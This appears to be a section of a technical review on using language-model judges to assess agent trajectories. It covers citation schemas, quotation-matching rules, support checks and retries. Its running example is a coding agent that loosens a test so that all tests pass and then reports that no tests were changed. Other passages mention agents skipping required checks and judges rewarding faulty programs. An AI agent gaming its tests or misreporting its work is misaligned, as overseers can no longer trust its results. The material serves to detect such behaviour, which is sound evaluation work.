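Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a strict version of evidence-first judging. Their judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries the same but showed the judges true labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. A judge that relied only on the summaries would have given the same ranking and similar reasons each time.

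In the Proof-Before-Preference method, the judge first writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, such as accuracy or fluency, and cites passages from the source document. The software then locks the notes. In a second turn the judge scores the summaries from the notes alone, and in a third it ranks them. Tapwal and colleagues, who developed the method, compared it with a judge that chose a summary and explained its choice, and with one that reasoned through the same criteria before choosing but could still adjust its reasons. They report that labels influenced the rankings and explanations markedly less under Proof-Before-Preference than under the other two methods.

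This supports putting the evidence first, but the method also splits the task into turns and prevents later edits, so the order may explain only part of the improvement. The experiment measured resistance to misleading labels, not whether the judge made fewer false claims about a trajectory.

A judge can set out its evidence before its verdict and still be misled. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Zhou in which judges reasoned step by step with a proposed answer in view and accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judges first had to solve the problem themselves, and could accept only answers that matched their own, they accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

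Gozel then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge programs while another model kept generating new versions of those that scored best. One task was to merge overlapping intervals. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 programs scored well but failed tests that neither the judge nor the generating model could see. The judge had cited the faulty line in the winning program as a reason for a perfect score and described what the line did. A check of that citation would have found nothing wrong with the citation itself.

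When the judge had to commit to its own solution first, no bad program scored well in either run. But on a second task, parsing durations, the judge's own solution was wrong, and the number of bad programs that scored well rose from 37 and 41 in the two runs to 50 and 75. So committing first helps only if the judge can do the task, and Gozel could predict whether it can by having it attempt the task a few times.

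A trajectory judge could apply this idea by writing down, before it sees the agent's run, what would show success, such as all 12 original tests passing with the test file unchanged. This would take a separate call. The benefit for trajectories is uncertain because Gozel's experiments cover only code.

### Citing an action that never happened

Many faults are omissions, and a judge can't quote something that isn't there. A schema that requires a step number and a quotation for every claim therefore works badly for claims such as "the agent never ran the tests".

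Sometimes a later step shows that the agent skipped an earlier one. In 50 of Mohammadi's trajectories, the agent issued a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible. The judge correctly named the refund as the faulty step each time. In these cases, the best step to cite is the action the agent took without the required check.

If the agent stops too early, no step contains the fault. Mohammadi had 50 trajectories of this kind and labelled the agent's last step as the location of the fault. The judge flagged 48 of them, but for 34 of those it gave a step number that was not in the trajectory. Many of those numbers may have referred to the missing next step, which would be a sensible answer, but the software discarded them, so no one can tell. The field required an integer, and the judge had no other way to report that a step was missing. A program should keep whatever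 the judge wrote, even if it doesn't match a real step.

The `absences` field avoids this problem by requiring a range of steps. If the judge claims that the agent didn't edit the parser in steps 4 to 6, a program can search all edits in those steps for a counterexample. The `due` field records the step where the action belonged. In the example this is step 4, where the agent edited the test instead. Keeping absences separate from other evidence also means that the program doesn't require a quotation that can't exist.

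The range must not include steps that the judge didn't see. This is a particular risk when software splits a transcript. Scout can combine answers from several segments with a rule that returns "yes" if any answer is "yes". If the question is whether the agent failed to run the tests, a segment without a test run could produce a "yes" even though the agent ran them in another segment. For questions about absence, the developer needs a different rule, or one judge that reads the whole transcript.

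A judge can overlook missing steps even when the verdict has a field for them. When Mohammadi used a language model to run the support agent, a rule-based checker flagged 13 of 60 runs, and all 13 had ended too early. A judge that checked every step flagged only six of the 13. In the other seven, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read like a solution. If the required actions are known in advance, as they were here, a program can detect missing ones more reliably than a judge. The rule-based checker also flagged all 50 of the planted early stops and all 50 refunds without an eligibility check.

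### Null, empty lists and "unclear"

A judge must fill a required integer field even when no step fits. Mohammadi's schema required the number of the first faulty step even for faultless trajectories. In one experiment, it also required this number from a judge that had seen only the customer's request and the final reply, so the judge could only guess.

A required field that accepts null is clearer than an optional field because it makes the judge answer explicitly. When an optional field is missing, the judge may have found nothing or may have skipped the question. For evidence, an empty list works the same way as null. The developer should mention these options in the prompt, since a judge may not use them even when the grammar allows them. Not every tool supports null. Transluce's list of supported types for Docent doesn't include it, so an empty list is safer there.

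The verdict needs a similar option. Suppose the software had cut the contents of the edit from step 4 of the date-parsing trajectory, and the judge saw only that the agent had changed some file. The right verdict would be "unclear", and `needed` would list the name of the file and the changed lines. Someone could then retrieve them and run the judge again. Confidence would be null because it would have no pass or fail to refer to.

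Models do not use such options reliably. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked four models questions about ranked preferences, including some with no definite answer. For example, a ranking of single items doesn't always show which of two bundles a person would prefer. The models almost always assumed that the bundle with the highest-ranked item was better, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They rarely mentioned this was an assumption.

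The models identified unanswerable questions more often when they could choose "there is not enough information to decide" from a list. On one type of question, this option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it even when the answer was clear. Hosseini and colleagues found the same trade-off when they let models return null for problems without a solution. The models identified more of the impossible problems, but they also declared solvable ones impossible.

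These were puzzles about preferences, so the effect may be larger or smaller for trajectories. Developers can measure it by giving the judge some trajectories with a clear answer and some with the decisive step removed. A good judge would answer "unclear" mostly for the second group.

How the program counts "unclear" also matters. In a Scout example, the judge decides whether a model knew that it was being tested, and the code converts "yes" to 1, "no" to 0 and "unsure" to 0.5. 100 unsure answers then have the same average as 50 yeses and 50 noes. Reporting the share of unclear verdicts separately avoids this. A reply that the program can't read is a separate case from an unclear verdict. Mohammadi's software would have counted such a reply as "no fault" with a confidence of 0.5, although none of the 2,000 verdicts was unreadable.

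### Whether requiring citations helps

Few experiments have compared the same judge with and without a citation requirement. The clearest is in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025). An agent attempted each of 361 computer tasks ten times, and a model summarised what each action had changed on the screen. GPT-5 then read the ten summaries and picked the best attempt, either with or without a requirement to cite the summaries in its reasoning.

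With citations, the judge chose a successful attempt on 60.2% of tasks, up from 59.1%, when GPT-5 Mini was the agent, and on 69.9%, up from 69.0%, when GPT-5 was. Each difference amounts to three or four tasks and could be chance. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured only whether the judge picked a successful attempt and didn't count false statements in its reasons, so the experiment can't show whether citations reduce them.

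The judge also cited summaries instead of the original record. In one case, the summarising model missed a minus sign and reported that the agent had set a photo's vibrancy to 17.0, when the screen showed −17.0. A judge that cited this summary accurately would have repeated the error. For this reason, the date-parsing schema requires quotations from the steps themselves.

Mohammadi also compared two schemas, one of which added a required step number. The judge's decisions and rationales were identical with both schemas on all 441 trajectories. But this judge was given no steps, and it wrote its reasoning and decision before the step number, so the new field was unlikely to change them.

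No published experiment seems to isolate how requiring citations affects hallucinated rationales. Such an experiment would give one judge the same trajectories under two schemas that differ only in the citation fields. People who don't know which schema produced a rationale would count the claims that the trajectory contradicts or doesn't contain. They would also have to count the true claims, because a judge that must cite everything may make fewer claims overall.

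## Checking that the cited step and quotation exist

A program can check whether the cited step is in the trajectory and contains the quoted words. This existence check needs no language model and gives the same result every time. The hard part is deciding how much the quotation can differ from the step's text and still count as a match.

### The check as an algorithm

For each quotation in the date-parsing schema, the program can proceed as follows:

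1. Look up the step number. If the trajectory has no such step, go to 4.
2. Select the part of the step that the source field names.
3. Search this part for the quotation exactly as the judge wrote it. If that fails, normalise both texts, which means removing differences of form such as extra spaces, and search again.
4. If the words still don't turn up, search the rest of the step and then every other step.
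5. Record whether the words occur where the judge said, in another part of the step, in another step or nowhere.

A quotation passes only if the words occur where the judge said. The wider search helps explain a failure, but the program shouldn't use it to correct the citation without telling anyone. *L-MARS* (2025), which describes a system for answering legal questions, has a similar rule. The model that checks citations must not "silently rescue" an invented web address with other evidence the system has retrieved.

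The program should search the text that the judge received, which may be shorter than the original log. If it searches the log instead, it could accept a quotation that the judge guessed without seeing. A failed search of the judge's text proves that the quotation isn't there, whereas failing to find an outside source rarely proves that the source doesn't exist. In a case from *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented legal citations, an agent couldn't find a court opinion in either of two databases and rightly concluded that this didn't prove the citation false.

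The program can check the source field only if the log separates the parts of each step. Mohammadi does this by printing each thought, call and observation on its own line. An observation can still contain the agent's own words. If an agent writes "all tests passed" in a notes file and later reads the file, the log records those words as an observation. A program can flag such cases by searching the agent's earlier calls for the same words.

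### Exact, normalised and token-overlap matches

An exact match requires the quotation to occur in the step character for character. A normalised match requires the same after the program has normalised both texts. A token-overlap match only requires enough of the words to agree.

*Spec 053* (2026), a design document for software that assesses depression from interview transcripts, describes a typical normalisation. The program straightens curly quotation marks, deletes invisible characters and anything in angle brackets, reduces each run of whitespace to one space and ignores case. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well models quote clinical guidelines. Their program also removes list bullets and table markup and treats different dashes as the same.

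Cleanup rules that are harmless in prose can damage code. Deleting everything in angle brackets turns `if a < b and c > d` into `if a d`, and deleting asterisks to remove markdown turns `2**3` into `23`. So it is safer to remove markdown only from thoughts and replies, and to change little more than whitespace in calls and observations.

For a token-overlap match, the program splits the quotation and a passage from the step into tokens, here words and numbers. It then computes

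similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of tokens that match in order and T is the total number of tokens in both texts. The quotation passes if its similarity to the best passage reaches a threshold.

*OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for checking whether research papers are as new as they claim, uses a more elaborate version. It compares fragments of at least 20 characters, called anchors, and accepts a quotation if its score is above 0.6:

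score = 0.7c̄ + 0.3h

Here h is the share of fragments in which at least 60% of the tokens match, and c̄ is the average match among those fragments. If neighbouring matches are more than 300 tokens apart, the program halves the score to at most 0.5, so a quotation assembled from distant passages always fails. But c̄ excludes the fragments that don't match. If one fragment out of ten matched perfectly and the model had invented the other nine, the quotation would still score 0.7 + 0.03 = 0.73 and pass.

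Quotations shortened with an ellipsis need a separate rule. Zhang and colleagues accept one if the fragments around the ellipsis occur in the cited section in the same order. They ignore fragments of fewer than ten characters and require at least two longer ones. For eleven of their fourteen models, at most 0.3% of citations passed only because of this rule. A developer therefore loses little by banning ellipses and asking the judge for a separate entry for each passage.

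### The date-parsing example

The following citations come from judges of the date-parsing agent. We assume the edit command in step 4 contains both the old assertion and the new one. The program uses only exact and normalised matches.

| Step | Source | Quotation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Call | "assert parse('3 May') == date(2026, 5, 3)" | Fails: there is no step 8, but the words occur in step 4 |
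| 3 | Observation | "all tests passed" | Fails: the words occur nowhere |
| 3 | Observation | "12 passed" | Fails: the words occur in step 5 |
| 6 | Observation | "no tests were changed" | Fails: the words come from the agent's reply |
| 6 | Reply | "no tests were changed" | Passes |
| 3 | Observation | "11 passed, 1 failed" | Passes |
| 5 | Observation | "12 passed" | Passes |

The first row shows why the program shouldn't correct citations automatically. The judge's verdict cites step 8 for the claim that the agent restored the original assertion. The quoted line is actually in step 4, where the agent was removing it. If the program changed the 8 to a 4, the false claim would have a valid citation.

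The last three citations pass even when the judge misuses them, for example by citing "11 passed, 1 failed" as proof of a successful run. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GAVEL, another fact-checking system, acknowledge the same limit in their check, which establishes that a quotation is present but not that it means what the model claims.

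### How strict matching miscounts real quotations

*TenetBench* shows how much the matching rule can change the result. Its judge reads a clause from a professional code of ethics, a scenario, a request and a chatbot's answer. The judge records separately whether the answer does what the request asks, whether it conflicts with the clause, and whether it refuses or warns. A fixed function then turns these three findings into an outcome. When the judge finds a conflict, it also quotes the conflicting part of the answer, if it can, and briefly explains how that part conflicts with the clause.

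The judge's verdicts were good by other measures. On 1,200 answers to requests designed to conflict with a clause, its findings about conflict agreed with the final human labels at 0.915 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The judge also usually changed its verdict when given a clause from another profession's code.

Its quotations did worse. The developers required in advance that a search find at least 95% of them word for word. They then checked 1,343 verdicts that an answer had violated a prohibition:

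| What the search found | Quotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact words | 837 | 62.3% |
| The exact words, apart from markdown | 288 | 21.4% |
| The words in shortened or reordered form | 133 | 9.9% |
| No match | 85 | 6.3% |

An exact search found only 62.3% of the judge's quotations. Ignoring markdown and accepting partial matches raised this to 93.7%, still just below the target. Most of the difference comes from formatting, because the judge often left out markdown symbols. If an answer contains "do \*\*not\*\* sign" and the judge quotes "do not sign", an exact search fails.

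The exact search missed 506 quotations, but 421 of these (83%) were in the answer in some form. Treating every failure as an invention would have overestimated the judge's inventions sixfold. Ignoring only markdown formatting would have raised the pass rate to 83.8%. The 133 shortened or reordered quotations are less clear, since such changes can alter the meaning. The 85 absent quotations don't prove that 85 verdicts were wrong, because a judge can reach the right verdict and misquote the evidence.

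The effect of the matching rule depends on the judge. Among the citations that Zhang and colleagues collected, 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's matched exactly, and the rest matched after normalisation. Only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's matched exactly, and normalisation raised this to 68.7%. Exact matching alone would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two models, putting it at 54.7 percentage points instead of 31.3.

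Strict matching can also reduce accuracy. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a program that accepts a fact from a document only if the model supplies an exact quotation. With a small open 8-billion-parameter model, the rule rejected correct facts. The model scored 45% with the rule and 60% on its own.

### Matches by accident

The opposite error is to accept a quotation that the step doesn't contain. Even an exact search can make this error, because it only compares characters. For example, "2 passed" occurs inside "12 passed", so a judge could misreport the number of passing tests without failing the check. To prevent this, the program can require matches to begin and end at word boundaries.

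Checking word boundaries doesn't help when the judge cuts a quotation short. For example, the words "tests were changed" occur in the agent's statement "no tests were changed". Handschuh and colleagues give a similar example, in which a search for "admitted" also finds "not admitted". The program can expand each quotation to the full sentence or line before anyone decides what it supports.

Short phrases often match by accident, and "passed" alone occurs in both test runs. A minimum length would reduce such matches but can exclude the best evidence. *OpenNovelty*'s minimum of 20 characters would rule out both "12 passed" and the 19-character "11 passed, 1 failed". It is better to count how often the quotation occurs in the cited part, and to ask for a longer one if it occurs more than once.

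Token overlap adds a more serious risk, because it can accept a quotation that means the opposite of the original. Suppose a tool returns "The deployment did not finish before the timeout", and the judge quotes it as "The deployment did finish before the timeout". The original has eight tokens and the quotation has seven, all of which match, so the similarity is (2 × 7) / (8 + 7), or 0.93. The quotation would pass at a threshold of 0.6 or even 0.9.

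Other tolerant rules can also accept a quotation that drops a "not". *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) lets a quotation differ from the source by inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, up to 15% of the quotation's length and never more than ten tokens. A quotation of seven or more tokens can therefore omit a "not" and still pass. The rule for ellipses would also accept "The deployment did … finish before the timeout", where the ellipsis replaces "not".

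Approximate matching can also miss a changed number. *Spec 053* leaves it off by default because it can accept paraphrases, but suggests a threshold of 0.85 for developers who turn it on. Its measure compares characters, and "12 passed" and "11 passed" score 0.89. A judge could therefore quote "12 passed" from the failed run in step 3, which printed "11 passed", and the check would accept it. *OpenNovelty*'s program removes punctuation from the start of each token, so it would miss a dropped minus sign.

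*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) tested different thresholds on 115 citations of scientific papers, comparing titles rather than quotations. At a threshold of 80%, the program accepted 24 invented citations and rejected one real one. At 90%, it accepted eight and rejected three. At 95%, it rejected more real citations, and overall accuracy didn't improve. Quotations probably need stricter rules than titles, because changing one word can reverse a quotation's meaning but rarely makes a title refer to a different paper.

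Even if only exact and normalised matches pass, a program can still use token overlap to find near misses. A reviewer can then use a near miss to identify the passage the judge may have had in mind.

### Allowing only existing step numbers

A schema that allows only existing step numbers prevents some failures. But if a judge would have cited a nonexistent step 8 for the restored assertion, the schema pushes it towards a real step, such as step 5.

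The order of the fields can affect whether the existence check catches an invented claim. In the date-parsing schema, the step number comes before the quotation. A judge that has just written 5 may then copy real words from step 5, such as "12 passed". The citation passes the check, although those words have nothing to do with a restored assertion. If the quotation came first, the judge might invent one, and the search would not find it.

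In principle, a grammar could also restrict quotations to text from the trajectory. Every quotation would then be real, so the existence check would be unnecessary, but the judge's claims could still be false. The developer would also lose a simple measure of how often the judge invents evidence.

So it seems better to accept any integer and check it afterwards, at least while the developer is still testing the judge. An impossible number can be informative. The one from Mohammadi's judge may have referred to the step that the agent should have taken next. Restricting the numbers makes more sense when someone will check what every citation supports anyway.

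### Responding to a failed check

The program can reject the citation, lower the weight of the verdict, send the case to a person or ask the judge to try again.

The program can reject a citation and still keep the verdict. If a judge fails the date-parsing agent and cites both the edit in step 4 and an invented quotation, the edit is enough to support the verdict. If no citation passes the check and the judge listed no missing actions, the program should change the verdict to "unclear".

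Several systems have rules of this kind. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to check whether a customer-support agent's files contain certain company rules. If the judge marks a rule as present but quotes text that isn't in the files, the program changes the answer to "absent". The program in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) changes a verdict to "not enough information" if the verdict breaks any of four rules. One of these requires the judge to have rated at least one passage as agreeing with the verdict, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

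Under Devanathan and colleagues' rule, a misquoted company rule counts as missing. If a program treated misquoted evidence of misconduct the same way and changed every unsupported "fail" to "pass", an agent that misbehaved could pass because the judge had misquoted the evidence against it. Handschuh and colleagues mention a hackathon entry with a similar flaw. It treated a reply that wasn't valid JSON as "clean".

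Strict rules can leave many cases undecided. Pavlíček and colleagues' system accepts a quotation only if it occurs in the cited passage and a second model independently agrees on what it shows. A program then derives the verdict from the accepted quotations. On 300 claims, the system abstained almost half the time and got 153 to 164 right, compared with 186 for a single small model. These results reflect more than the quotation check, since the second model could also reject real quotations.

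Lowering the weight keeps more verdicts, but without a test the developer can only guess how far to lower it. One way to test this is to run the judge on trajectories with known answers and compare its accuracy when all its citations pass with its accuracy when at least one fails.

A person can usually tell whether a flagged quotation is real, but the matching rule determines how many cases they have to read. In *TenetBench*, an exact search would have flagged 506 verdicts for review, while a search that ignored markdown would have flagged 218. The reviewer should decide before seeing the judge's verdict. *TenetBench* hid the verdicts from its annotators because people tend to approve a verdict they have already seen.

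### Why first-attempt failures should stay on record

A retry takes little compute and works well for clerical errors, such as a wrong step number, and a specific error message helps. When Handschuh and colleagues had a model repair syntax errors in formal rules, it succeeded at the first request in all ten runs when the message named the fix, but in only five of ten when the message was vaguer.

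Retries are riskier when the judge has invented its evidence. Suppose a judge passes the date-parsing agent and quotes "all tests passed" from step 3. The program rejects the quotation because those words don't occur there. The judge keeps its verdict and now quotes "12 passed" from step 5, which does contain those words. The program accepts the new citation, but the judge has only found a better quotation for a verdict it had already given. Anyone who sees only the final answer won't know that the first quotation was invented.

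Telling the judge that a quotation is missing also gives it no new information about the agent. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), Qwen3-32B sometimes made final claims without running an available check. The experiment restarted the model from the same point with different replies. The model corrected every claim when the reply contained the missing evidence and none when the reply contained no information. These results come from a single setup and may not apply to a judge, which already has the whole trajectory and could in theory reread it.

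Showing a model its failed attempt can make a retry less likely to succeed. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a Qwen model proved 46 theorems on retry when it was told only that its last attempt had failed, 23 when it saw the failed proof, and 28 when it saw the proof and the error messages. A DeepSeek model proved 32, 8 and 11 in the same three conditions. Judging a trajectory is a different task, but these results are a reason to try a fresh run in which the judge doesn't see its earlier answer. If the new verdict differs from the first, the developer also learns that the verdict is unstable.

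Retries can hide how often a judge invents quotations. Suppose it does so in 6.3% of its answers, as in *TenetBench*, and each attempt is independent. After one retry, 0.063², or 0.4%, of the final answers would still contain an invented quotation, and after two retries 0.025%, even though the judge would still invent quotations in 6.3% of its attempts.

The program should store the verdict, citations and check results of every attempt, and report the failure rate of first attempts separately. It should also record the type of each failure. *L-MARS*, for instance, has separate labels for a citation that it can't find, a claim without a citation and an error in the checker itself. If the transcripts are confidential, the program can follow *Spec 053* and log only the number and length of the rejected quotations, along with a code that identifies each one without revealing its text.

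Retries also need a limit. Handschuh and colleagues stop after a fixed number of attempts, or when the same error message appears twice in a row. If the judge still has not given valid evidence by then, the program can record the verdict as "unclear" or pass the case and the failed attempts to a person.

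## Checking that the cited step supports the claim

After a quotation passes the existence check, a person or a model still has to decide whether it supports the claim. This support check takes more work than a text search and can be wrong.

### How a real quotation can fail

When a judge cites "11 passed, 1 failed" from step 3 as proof of a successful run, the quotation contradicts the claim. A quotation can also be consistent with a claim without proving it. For example, "12 passed" doesn't prove that the bug is fixed. A passing test run also doesn't show that the final code works if the agent edited the code afterwards.

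Researchers ask the same question about academic references. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which classifies misrepresented scientific citations, treats the sentence around a citation as a claim and checks whether a specific passage in the cited work supports it.

### Splitting, pairing and labelling

The check starts by splitting the rationale into single claims. The date-parsing schema already separates most of them, since each entry holds one claim, but the explanation may contain several more.

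Next, the program pairs each claim with the full text of the steps it cites and any context the checker needs. Choosing that context is difficult because a checker given only step 5 may accept "12 passed" as proof of a fix, while one given the whole trajectory has to repeat most of the judge's work. For claims about test runs, the program could add every edit since the previous run, which would include step 4.

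The checker then labels each claim as supported if the steps establish it, contradicted if they show it to be false, and undecided if they do neither. Without the "undecided" label, a checker may treat missing evidence as proof of an error.

*EVIDENT* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, divides the work in a similar way. A model must first list what the screenshots show, without looking at the agent's answer or deciding whether the agent succeeded. In later steps, it matches the answer's claims to this list and checks whether the evidence supports them. The agent's thoughts don't count as evidence unless the same information is visible on the screen.

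Suppose a judge passes the date-parsing agent and gives the following reasons. All four of its quotations are real.

| Claim | Citation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edited the parser | Step 2, the edit command | Supported |
| The first test run was a success | Step 3, "11 passed, 1 failed" | Contradicted |
| All tests passed in the last run | Step 5, "12 passed" | Supported |
| The bug is fixed | Step 5, "12 passed" | Undecided, because step 4 loosened a test |
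| The agent did not change the tests | None | No citation to check |

To combine these labels, the program can remove the failed claims and check whether the rest still justify the verdict. This is better than rejecting every rationale that contains a failed claim, which would discard a well-supported verdict because of one careless sentence. Here the program would keep the claims that the agent edited the parser and that all tests passed in the last run. Together they don't show that the bug is fixed or that the tests are unchanged, so the verdict should become "unclear".

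A "fail" usually needs less evidence than a "pass", which needs support for every part of the criterion. For example, one supported claim that the agent changed a test is enough for a "fail".

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures summarise the labels. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that have enough support from their citations:

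precision = supporting citations / all citations

recall = supported claims / all claims

All four citations in the table's rationale would pass the existence check, but only two support their claims, so the rationale's precision is 2/4, or 50%. Two of its five claims have support, so its recall is 2/5, or 40%.

If a claim needs two steps together, each of those citations counts as supporting. A judge can sometimes raise its recall by citing more steps, but irrelevant ones lower its precision. A judge can also score 100% on both measures by making a single obvious claim, such as "All tests passed in the last run", so developers should also report the number of claims. Neither measure accounts for evidence the judge left out.

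### Wrong support can far outnumber invention

Law offers the clearest comparison of the two kinds of error. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, had 15 models answer legal questions from memory. For 350 of the questions, a judge model classified every legal norm that the answers cited by number:

| Citation | Share of 5,140 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 53.2% |
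| A real norm that does not support the claim | 45.2% |
| A norm that does not exist | 1.6% |

Models cited a real but wrong norm 28 times as often as they invented one. A check that the cited norm exists would have passed 98.4% of the citations, although almost half were wrong. Accuracy ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nemotron 49B.

GPT-5.4 was also the judge, but a legal team reviewed the same answers without seeing its decisions. The judge agreed with the team in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In the other 9%, the team found an error that the judge had missed, so the true share of answers with bad citations may be higher than the judge's figure.

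These are legal answers, not judges' rationales. The models had no documents to consult, whereas a trajectory judge is given the steps and should cite the wrong one less often. But access to a source doesn't prevent unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* (2026), which evaluates automated fact-checking, reports that in an October 2026 test, the newest models from four leading companies added unsupported claims to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries of documents they had been given.

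Biomedical citations show a similar but smaller gap. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved research questions, almost every citation led to a real paper, but 15.9% of 4,649 real citations did not support their claims. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some papers whose full text contained the evidence.

### Which citation errors a checking agent catches

LePhantomCite, the benchmark in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measures whether agents can find such errors. It contains 1,300 legal excerpts with five types of error: invented cases, case names that don't match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. The agents could search the web and a free database of court opinions.

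Every model except the small Qwen3-8B found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names, but no model reliably found wrong page numbers. GPT-5, which found the most errors overall, caught 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. A wrong page number resembles a citation of the wrong step, but much of the difficulty came from missing data, a problem that numbered trajectories don't have. About 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

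False accusations were common. Only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. The figure for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 was higher, at 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the planted errors, while GPT-5 found 84.4%. Some false accusations came from treating a citation's absence from the database as proof that it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the 132 correct citations that the database didn't contain, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

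GPT-5 also needed an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt, although half of the excerpts cited no more than two cases. Checking support in a trajectory should take far fewer steps, since the program can supply the cited steps directly.

### Small entailment models

The checker that takes the least compute is an entailment model, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It typically returns a score, and the program accepts a claim if the score reaches a threshold. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5. Its system first checks by rule that the evidence exists, then splits a description into claims and scores each against its evidence. On 56 pairs of claims and evidence, a small entailment model agreed with human labels 84% of the time, the same rate as a large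 model with a prompt.

Developers can train such a checker themselves. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a compact model trained on a single graphics processor, using examples that contain short reasoning followed by "YES" or "NO". A checker with only these two answers can't distinguish a contradicted claim from an undecided one, so it would give the same answer for the citation of step 3 as a success and for the claim that the bug is fixed.

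Long texts are harder to check. In the leaderboard results that *GauntletScore* discusses, the six checkers with the highest averages scored only 63.9 to 67.8 out of 100 on full-length news articles.

Wang and Gao (2026), in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, measured how much money and time a checker saves by not writing explanations. JEV, a model that returns only fixed answers and probabilities, looked for unsafe behaviour in 5,219 trajectories. It cost about $0.0002 per trajectory and typically took one second. Four language models that also wrote explanations cost between $0.0013 and $0.0149 per trajectory and typically took 8 to 36 seconds.

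JEV caught more unsafe trajectories than GLM-5.2, the best of the four, but also wrongly flagged more safe ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, JEV caught 79.2% of the unsafe trajectories, and 77.1% of those it flagged were unsafe. GLM-5.2 caught 64.1%, and 91.9% of those it flagged were unsafe. Both did much worse on trajectories with more than 16 steps than on those with five to eight. The test asked for verdicts on whole trajectories, so a support check that supplies only a few steps may avoid some of this decline.

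A developer can also combine the two types of model. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), JEV judges the claims it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger model. This helps most when the two models make mistakes on different claims, which can happen even if their overall accuracy is the same.

### A second judge

A larger model can follow an inference across several steps and explain its decision. It costs more, though often only a few cents. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for reading long documents, GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels on factual consistency 90.8% of the time, at about 1.6 cents per question. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much and agreed 90.7% of the time.

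The closest test on trajectories is in *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which trains search agents by rewarding each step that uncovers needed evidence. A judge model receives a list of factual claims and the numbered results of the agent's searches. For each claim, it names the earliest result that explicitly states the fact, and it may not count the agent's own inferences.

Luo and colleagues had people review the judge's decisions on 67 claims from ten trajectories. The judge was right 91.0% of the time about whether a claim had support, and it identified the first supporting result with 94.0% accuracy. If the claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first figure would be about 82% to 96%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the claims come from only ten trajectories.

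When unsupported claims are rare, a checker with 91% accuracy can be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose that 5 of 100 claims lack support and that the checker is right 91% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It will flag about 4.6 of the 5 unsupported claims and 8.6 of the 95 supported ones, so about two in three flags will be wrong.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger test, RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 cases contains an agent's work, one requirement and a human label for whether the work meets it. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern coding trajectories, which average 49,400. A judge has to find the relevant evidence itself, so the task is harder than checking a cited step.

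Peng and colleagues scored 18 models by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet requirements. Guessing scores 50. Human annotators made mistakes too, when measured against the final labels:

| Material | Best judge | Human annotators | Weakest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.7 | 94.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, 51.6 |
| Coding trajectories | GPT-5.4, 89.4 | 90.5 | Llama 3.1 8B, 61.7 |

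The best judges thus came close to human accuracy or matched it. They made two typical mistakes. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement. In one case, an assistant that had to keep its hidden instructions secret refused to reveal a password but mentioned the instruction that forbade this, and the judge passed the assistant because it had refused. At other times, they added conditions that the requirement didn't contain, such as specific wording.

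Judges also did worse when they had to check several requirements in one call. On coding trajectories, every model Peng and colleagues tested this way lost accuracy with four or five requirements per call, often by more than ten points. A support check should therefore probably handle one claim at a time, at least when the steps are long.

Telling the judge to demand explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on coding trajectories by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

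### Human review

People are the most expensive checkers. The labels for RuVerBench took about 500 hours of skilled work, or 12 minutes per case. Two groups labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of cases before resolving their differences. People also tend to overlook omissions. They too should make their own judgement before they see the verdict.

People don't have time to check every citation in a large evaluation. Their time is better spent on the claims where the models' verdicts differ, and on a random sample to estimate how often the models are wrong.

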